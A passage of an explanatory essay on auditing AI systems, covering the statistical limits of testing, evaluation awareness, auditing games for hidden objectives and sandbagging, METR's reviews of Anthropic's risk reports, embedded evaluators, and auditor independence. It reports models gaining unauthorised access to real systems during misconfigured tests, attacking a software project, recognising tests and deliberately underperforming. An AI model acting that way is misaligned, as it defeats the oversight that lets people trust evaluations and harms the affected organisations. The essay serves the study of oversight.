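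The argument still holds, with one exception. Nobody can fly an airliner for a billion test hours, but a developer can run three million conversations in parallel within days and have software grade them. Running enough trials is therefore often feasible for AI, though making those trials meet the assumptions behind the arithmetic is much harder.

### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The retailer's test complaints came from the website, so they are a poor guide to how the model will perform on the phone line. The retailer could solve this by testing on a sample of real calls, but a developer testing a model before release has no users to sample.

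Testers can also be wrong about their own test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. An auditor who had relied on the written description of these tests would have wrongly reported that the models had no internet access.

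Trials also have to be independent, and rewordings of one message are not. If software makes 1,000 variations of each of 3,000 scenarios, and the variations of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the three million trials provide little more evidence than 3,000 would. The bound is then about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

Safeguards can fail on the same inputs. Suppose an AI agent falls for 1 percent of manipulative messages, and a filter misses 1 percent of them. If the two failed independently, one message in 10,000 would get past both. Suppose instead that 2 percent of the messages are unusually tricky, that the agent and the filter each independently fail on half of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each still has a failure rate of 1 percent, but one message in 200 gets past both, 50 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate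 teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because the same inputs were hard for every team.

A third assumption, that nobody adapts to the safeguards, fails almost as soon as a product has users. A fraudster who finds a phrase that works will use it again and may sell it to others, so the failure rate can rise suddenly even if the agent hasn't changed. The retailer's staff adapt too. An employee who has approved 2,000 correct requests in a row may stop looking up the orders, and a test of the approval step in its first month would not show this.

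Each time a developer trains a model until it passes a set of test questions, those questions become weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other situations. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. The usual remedy is to keep some questions secret, but this stops working once the developer uses them to choose between versions of the model.

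### Models that recognise a test

The last assumption is that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves when it does. Only 300,000 of three million clean trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, more trials provide no further evidence. The auditor rarely knows the percentage, and without it cannot give the bound a definite value.

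In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

An improvement in test results is hard to interpret when the model says it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The replay cannot show whether they attacked less often because they are safer or because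 they are better at recognising the test.

Believing that it is in a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and actions that would have been harmless in one did real damage to someone's security. An auditor has to consider what a model does when it mistakes real use for a test, as well as the reverse.

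Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, auditors can make tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, or examine its internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reading the reasoning is becoming less dependable.

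### Auditors facing a known hidden defect

Nobody knows what an audit of a real model has missed. Researchers have therefore built models with a deliberate defect and asked auditors to find it without telling them what it was.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever an automated scoring system would rate highly, even when the user would not want it. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as most outside testers do, and did not find it.

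The result is encouraging about the value of access, but it comes from four teams and one model. It also doesn't show how often auditors would raise false alarms, because no team examined a model without a hidden flaw. The teams were playing a game built around such a flaw, so they had much more reason to keep looking than an auditor who has found nothing after two weeks at a paying client.

Human teams are expensive, so Anthropic tried AI investigators on the same problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single investigator found the underlying objective in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42 percent.

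The UK AI Security Institute studied deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", a defect that matters more for tests of dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which performed below their true ability in certain conditions. A second team examined the models through conversations, their internal workings and further training, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. The most useful method was further training on a single correct answer, which usually brought out the hidden ability. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged some of them.

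A developer can tolerate false alarms of this kind because it can give every model the extra training before testing it, and then it matters little which ones were holding back. These false alarms are a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a company's model deceived its testers.

*AuditBench* (2026) moved from single cases to a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. It compared how well an AI investigator performed with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator find more, and success depended heavily on how the behaviour had got into the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method with a good record on one kind of defect will find another.

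How much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed depends on the method's detection rate, the share of existing flaws it finds. If 50 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, an investigator that finds 13 percent of the flaws and raises no false alarms would clear about 994 models, of which about 44 are flawed. The chance that a cleared model is flawed would fall only slightly, from 5 percent to 4.4 percent. An investigator that found 90 percent of the flaws would lower it to about 0.5 percent. Audit reports on frontier models seldom include the detection rate of the methods used, and nobody has a good estimate of it for flaws that arise by accident instead of by design.

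### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. Of these, misalignment depends most on the model's own behaviour. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

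In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument runs through several claims with carefully graded wording:

- The models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, on models that it deliberately trained to be misaligned, on the training of the models in question, and on its alignment tests.
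- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The wording about safeguards is the weakest of the three. The company expects its monitoring and other barriers to help if a model is badly misaligned and nobody knows it, but would not count on them. The low rating therefore depends mostly on the models' limited abilities and the absence of hidden misalignment.

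*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

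Limited capability is easier to rely on than good aims. A model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its aims, so the evaluator does not have to establish them. Testers can also push a model to do its best on hard tasks, but they cannot easily make it reveal its aims. The sandbagging experiments show that capability tests can mislead too, but a model would have to hide its skills across many kinds of work, including the ordinary work customers pay for.

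Jurkovic and colleagues put less trust in the evidence about safeguards and alignment. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the assessment would have reached "low" either way, that result is little evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic itself acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that models may have stronger covert abilities, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find.

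Relying on limited capability will be a problem in future because evaluators are finding it harder to show what models cannot do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It judged, based on trends and some additional information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR drew on much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July.

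Evaluators can fill such gaps with evidence from public use. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence, and it avoids the problem of models recognising tests, but it depends on people noticing incidents. In January, an early version of the same model broke into a real system during one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and nobody knew until August. That case came from testing rather than public use, so it does not contradict METR, but it does show that an incident can go unnoticed for months.

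A regulator who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that METR accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but found the argument for it inadequate. In terms of the second premise, the claim may well be true, but the company's evidence does not establish it. Cotra thinks the difficulty is general, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured, standard claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" such claims is premature. That concern is fair for claims about misalignment, but less so for claims about an approval step, where both the claim and the test are clear.

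### How a conclusion expires

Even a well-supported conclusion describes the system only as it was when tested. The retailer can make old results unreliable in at least four ways, and it may not think of any of them as a change to the agent's safety.

| What changes | In the refund example | What the old tests no longer support | A trigger for new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The outside developer replaces the model | Almost any claim about the agent's answers | A new version number |
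| Prompt | The retailer adds "be generous to loyal customers" to the agent's instructions | The measured rate of wrong refunds | Any edit to the instructions |
| Tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | The estimate of the largest possible loss | Any new permission |
| Users | A fraud ring starts sharing tricks that work | The assumption that test messages resemble real ones | A jump in refused requests or in refunds per customer |

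If auditors test the 500-dollar limit directly, without going through the agent, the result still holds when the model or prompt changes, because it never depended on the agent's behaviour. It no longer holds once the gift cards are added. Auditors can make their conclusions last longer by basing them, where possible, on controls that don't depend on the agent's behaviour.

Developers release frontier models so quickly that a risk assessment can stop covering a company's strongest model within months. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By April, the conclusion no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had unveiled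 Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date, and by then Anthropic had released another model.

Insurance policies usually run for a year, but the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. If that continued, agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at its start. Loss records from past years become outdated just as fast, so Trout and colleagues recommend regular performance tests and red-teaming while a policy is in force. The quarterly tests under AIUC-1 are one example.

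Brundage and colleagues propose checking each aspect of a company as often as its speed of change requires. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the aspects that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. This is sensible, but an extra review happens only if someone notices the event and reports it, and a company that wants to avoid a review has a reason to describe a major change as minor.

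After a trigger, the auditor has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Strictly, none of it does, and the count of clean trials restarts at zero. In practice, auditors rerun the old tests on the new version and treat matching results as a sign that little has changed. Matching results are fairly good evidence about the cases in those tests, but poor evidence about the new version's new capabilities, since nobody wrote tests for them.

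Continuous monitoring observes real use, so it does not rely on tests resembling that use. It detects frequent failures sooner than rare ones. If the retailer's agent starts to fail on 1 percent of its 200 daily refunds, and the monitor catches half of the failures, it will catch one a day on average, and the chance that it catches none in three days is about 5 percent. If the failure rate rises only to one in 10,000, it takes 300 days for the chance of catching none to fall to that level.

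Monitors also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, the software that flags dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not spotted earlier. The company retroactively revised its view of some chemical and biological risks, which it had rated too favourably from the start. An auditor can reduce the danger of unnoticed failures by feeding the monitor known bad cases at unannounced times and counting how many it catches.

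If a monitor needs to see a few failures by a refund agent before it raises an alarm, those failures cost the retailer a few hundred dollars. But when a harm must not happen even once, the first failure the monitor observes may be the catastrophe, so assurance has to come from limits on what the model can do.

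## The auditor's independence, access and accountability

An insurer learns something from a clean report on the retailer's refund agent only if the auditor would have written a different report about a worse agent. The auditor therefore has to see the relevant facts, know how to interpret them, be free to report them, and face consequences if the report is wrong. If any one of these conditions is missing, the report is unreliable. For example, an expert who sees only the approval records the retailer selected can miss as much as a novice who sees everything.

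The retailer normally chooses and pays the auditor. Every audit firm knows that it may lose clients if it gets a reputation for unfavorable findings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the readings to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

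- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers measured again at a random selection of plants (a "back-check") and compared their readings with the auditor's.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules were also more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors.

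The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and back-checks can be used on their work too, at least for audits like the retailer's. A second firm could draw another 60 refunds from the same bank records and see whether it reaches the same result. Software is in one respect easier to recheck than a chimney, because a company can keep the exact version of the agent that the auditor tested, while past emissions can't be measured again.

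Frontier developers are harder to audit this way than Gujarat's plants. Smoke has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so two honest engineers should get similar readings. Evaluators judging whether a model has hidden aims have no such unit, so they can honestly disagree. Random assignment also requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough firms to audit its hundreds of plants, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. The plants also had a regulator that could close them down, whereas honest reports about an AI developer may change little if nobody with power acts on them.

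### What an auditor can see

Two years before most current arrangements existed, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send messages to a model. They distinguished this from "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the company's own test results.

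| What the auditor gets | What it makes possible | What the auditor could learn about the refund agent | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages to the finished system | Trying ordinary and hostile requests | The agent pays when a customer claims that a supervisor has agreed | Why it paid, and whether staff already knew |
| The model's internals | Stronger attacks, further training, examining what happens inside the model | The model has a hidden tendency that ordinary messages did not bring out | A second agent that nobody mentioned |
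| Staff and records | Interviews, logs, minutes, earlier test results | Managers saw the fault in March and released the new version anyway | Faults that nobody at the company has noticed |

Whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor depends on the claim being tested. To test the approval step, the retailer's auditor needs the payment software and the bank records. The auditor could learn almost nothing about that step from the model's weights, and the retailer couldn't provide them anyway because the outside developer has them. When the claim is about the model itself, access to internals can determine the audit's outcome. In the experiment in which four teams searched for a planted objective, the only team to miss it was the one without the weights and training data.

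The timing of access also matters for frontier models. Outside evaluators used to receive a model after training had finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before anyone outside has access to it. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is a natural candidate for the embedded work it recommends. But the argument about internal use is hard to fault, since an evaluator who first sees a model in the week of its release cannot know what it did in the previous three months.

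Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about this much access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. Reading on the premises seems workable. The summaries are riskier, because an auditor assessing whether a model can be trusted would have to rely on a model's summary of the files, perhaps one produced by the same company's model.

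### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, two frontier developers agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It says its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

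OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for those two assessors in some detail.

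| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and length | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; selected tests and transcripts |
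| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask for it where material is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for it where material is not public |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic says it has no veto | No use of staff conversations without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |

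OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. None of these terms lets a developer veto unwelcome conclusions, which is an improvement over a private contract whose terms outsiders never see. But the developer's control over evidence can have some of the effects of a veto.

A developer's strongest model is often one that it has not released, and Apollo Research's case for embedding rests partly on the danger from such models. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the rules bar it from publishing anything about that model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but an insurer or regulator that reads the public report won't know whether the internal model did better or worse.

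The rule about conversations at OpenAI is more defensible, but it also has a drawback. According to Apollo Research's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against gossip and misunderstandings. But suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, and no document mentions it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. A busy reader might miss that disclosure.

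Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond the original agreement and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It also says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On the published terms, that criticism looks right for Transluce and Apollo Research. Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, so much of its work is closer to advice than to assurance.

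Anthropic provided a first example of how redaction works in practice. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from their report, a wider right than the set categories it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

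METR had an easier time earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from a few cases marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A short statement like this is very useful to an insurer, because two reports with the same conclusion can differ greatly in how much of their reasoning an outsider can check.

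The November redactions led to a dispute with Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and on 4 December White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up rival developers, and that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is persuasive, because a fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse a private reading than to refuse publication. But the committee would still need someone who could interpret the material, and Anthropic would need to trust that it stayed private.

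The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority. An examiner enters a bank under legal powers and reports to an authority that can order changes, whereas METR has access only because Anthropic allows it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Gyges is right about authority, but METR can still supply information, and it has used its position to publish criticism, including its finding that Anthropic's argument about misalignment was far from adequate.

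### Experts who know each other

METR's closeness to AI companies is harder to dismiss. METR discloses, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants would usually treat it as a conflict of interest if an auditor had lived with or dated someone at the client.

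If METR hired only people with no ties to AI developers' staff, it would struggle to find evaluators who understand the work. Few people know how a frontier model is trained, and many of them have worked for the same companies, studied together or share friends. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and who hold no equity in the company. A ban on equity is easy to enforce, but nobody can write an equally simple rule about friendship.

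An auditor's expertise also has to fit the job. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, points out that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The retailer needs someone who understands payment systems at least as well as language models. A firm of machine-learning researchers might spend weeks attacking the agent without checking what happens when a request goes unanswered for 24 hours.

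In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audit teams drawn from several organisations, disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. These rules are sensible, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. However, the paper's long author list includes staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which do, or could do, the kind of work it recommends.

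### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps companies prepare for it, certifies their agents and sells insurance for the ones that pass. The objection to this arrangement is that AIUC earns money from certificates, and a stricter standard would probably mean fewer of them.

The accounting profession has had trouble with auditors who also sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

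AIUC replies that it bears losses on the agents it certifies. If it passed a dangerous agent, it would have to pay claims, while an ordinary certifier would keep its fee. This is a serious argument, because few other auditors face such a loss and insurers have a long record of paying for good safety tests. Its strength depends on numbers that a buyer would have to ask for.

Suppose AIUC earned $30,000 in fees and premiums from a careless retailer whose agent was likely to cause $50,000 in claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would expect to lose $20,000 and should refuse the certificate. But insurance sellers often pass most of a risk to other insurers. If AIUC paid only a tenth of the claims and kept the full $30,000, it would expect to pay $5,000 and could make $25,000 by certifying an agent it should reject. The other insurers would eventually notice, though perhaps not for several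 years.

The reply also applies only to harm that the policy covers. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC bears no loss when the certified agent fails. It also bears no loss for harm above the policy limit or harm to people who never make a claim. Unlike AIUC, Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for insurers, did not sell the policies. Insurers benefited from accurate tests, but no single insurer gained from passing a particular product.

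An outside body could remove most of the worry, without breaking up the business, by retesting a random sample of certified agents and publishing how often its results agreed with AIUC's. Once AIUC has insured enough certified and uncertified agents, it could also publish the losses for the two groups side by side.

### The allegations against Delve

Auditors might sign whatever their clients need. In March 2026, for example, an anonymous writer calling themselves DeepDelver accused the compliance company Delve of faking the work behind hundreds of reports. Delve sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits, and start-ups, including many that build AI products, used it to get reports quickly. DeepDelver alleged that Delve had supplied made-up evidence of board meetings and tests and had drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the customer, and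 that nearly all its customers had gone to a few audit firms that approved the results.

Delve denied this. It said that it sells automation software and does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors write the opinions, and that the documents were templates for customers to adapt. It later described the accusations as an attack that used stolen data, and offered customers new audits at no charge. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, ended their relationship. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, said it would redo its certifications with a Delve competitor and an auditor of its own choosing.

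The dispute is informative whichever side is right. Delve says in its defence that the auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the opinions. If so, each customer's report was only as good as the work of an audit firm that the customer may never have spoken to. In the arrangement that DeepDelver described, nobody involved would have had an immediate reason to complain, because losses would come later and fall on someone else. In the meantime, the start-up would get its report, the software company would sell a subscription, the auditor would collect a fee, and the start-up's own customers would see a familiar document.

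An underwriter who receives hundreds of SOC 2 reports can check for copied audit work at little cost by comparing the reports with software. Much of their wording is standard, so similar paragraphs are weak evidence of copying. But if the reports on fifty unrelated companies describe the auditor's tests in the same words, down to the typing errors, the underwriter should ask the auditor why.

### Whether an auditor must look for fraud

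The longest legal fight over this question concerned Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. European law required a certifier to approve PIP's quality system before the company could sell its products, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had done so. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

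Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. An auditor who compares the retailer's approval log with its bank records is doing the same kind of check. Both checks are useful because a dishonest company can stage a factory visit more easily than it can alter its suppliers' bills.

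The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but that they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether a product met the requirements if they had evidence that it might not. The duty to investigate therefore depends on suspicion, and an auditor who looks at very little rarely has grounds for suspicion. TÜV, the certifier in the case, had no duty to look at the invoices that could have obliged it to investigate.

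An English judge wrote in 1896 that a financial auditor was "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", but modern standards expect auditors to plan their work so that it is reasonably likely to find material errors in the accounts, whether accidental or deliberate. European law on medical devices now also requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. How far an AI auditor must look for deception depends mostly on the contract. Under the lower two assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the auditor doesn't claim to detect a determined deception, so a reader should not assume that the audit would have caught one.

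Courts also disagreed about whom TÜV was liable to. The Court of Justice left the matter to each country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. But in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer that had paid for replacement operations, it held that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards women who had received the implants. More than ten years after the fraud came to light, patients with the same product and certifier therefore had different prospects in Germany and France.

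Accountants have long resisted liability to everyone who reads a report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty to investors who rely on the accounts to buy shares. An insurer that merely receives a copy of the retailer's report may be in the same position as those investors. It can improve its chances of holding the audit firm liable by asking the firm, before the work starts, for a letter accepting that the insurer will rely on the report, but the retailer's customers have no such opportunity.

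### What would make auditors more honest

A simple calculation helps to compare the remedies. Suppose an auditor gains *B* by writing a falsely clean report, mainly because it keeps the client. Someone later discovers the error with probability *q*, which costs the auditor *L* in damages, penalties and lost business. Honesty pays if:

q × L > B

If the retailer's business is worth 50,000 dollars in future profit to the audit firm, and the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the firm must stand to lose more than 2.5 million dollars to be deterred from writing a false report. Few small firms have that much to lose. If a second auditor rechecks one report in five and reliably finds any false ones, the loss needed falls to 250,000 dollars, so back-checks can deter firms too small to pay enormous damages.

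Liability remains useful against large firms, but audit contracts often cap damages, and the auditor's insurer may pay much of what is left. If the potential liability is very large, good firms may refuse to audit frontier models, or may hedge their reports so heavily that nobody can use them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor followed established best practices. That seems right, as long as someone other than the auditors defines those practices.

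Rotation is less promising. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, and the European Union generally requires large companies to change their audit firm after ten. A new auditor has no past opinions to defend and may well find what the old one overlooked. But the company still chooses and pays the new firm, so the gain *B* remains. In frontier AI, a new team would also need months to get to know the company, and there may be only three or four teams to choose from.

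Payment matters more, because it affects *B* directly. Insurers could pay for audits themselves. Before selling a policy, an insurer has a stronger interest in an accurate audit than the retailer does. After a large loss, though, it may prefer an auditor who finds that the retailer broke the policy's conditions. A public body that collects a levy from AI companies and assigns auditors from a list would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would need a steady budget and enough staff to notice poor audits.

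METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. This removes the pressure from fees, but an evaluator whose purpose is to study frontier models still depends on access to them, which a developer can decline to renew. For such a group, *B* is being invited back. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than any change in who pays. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

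Accreditation mainly addresses skill. An accreditor can check that an audit firm employs people who know how to test a language model and that it has rules on conflicts of interest, but cannot tell from the paperwork whether the firm follows those rules when a large client is unhappy. The auditors who signed for Delve's customers were licensed, yet doubts about their work remained. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects audits of public companies. It could recheck audits as well as read firms' policies. Rules on who may audit differ widely. Illinois's SB 315 sets independence requirements, while the White House accord does not specify who may be an auditor.

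The retailer's insurer can make a small check of the audit a condition of the policy, without waiting for a new institution. It can choose 20 refunds from the bank's records itself and have its own clerk look up the orders. If the audit firm reported no wrongly approved refunds but 15 percent of the refunds were wrongly approved, the clerk would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

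## How regulators use audits, and what required audits have delivered

A regulator that doubts the retailer's audit report can recheck 20 refunds, demand the full records, fine the retailer or order it to switch the agent off. A regulator can also use an audit report as evidence that the retailer obeys the law, as a reason to open an inquiry, or as a condition for selling a product or getting legal protection. How far it should trust the report depends on the use, because a mistake does more harm in some uses than in others.

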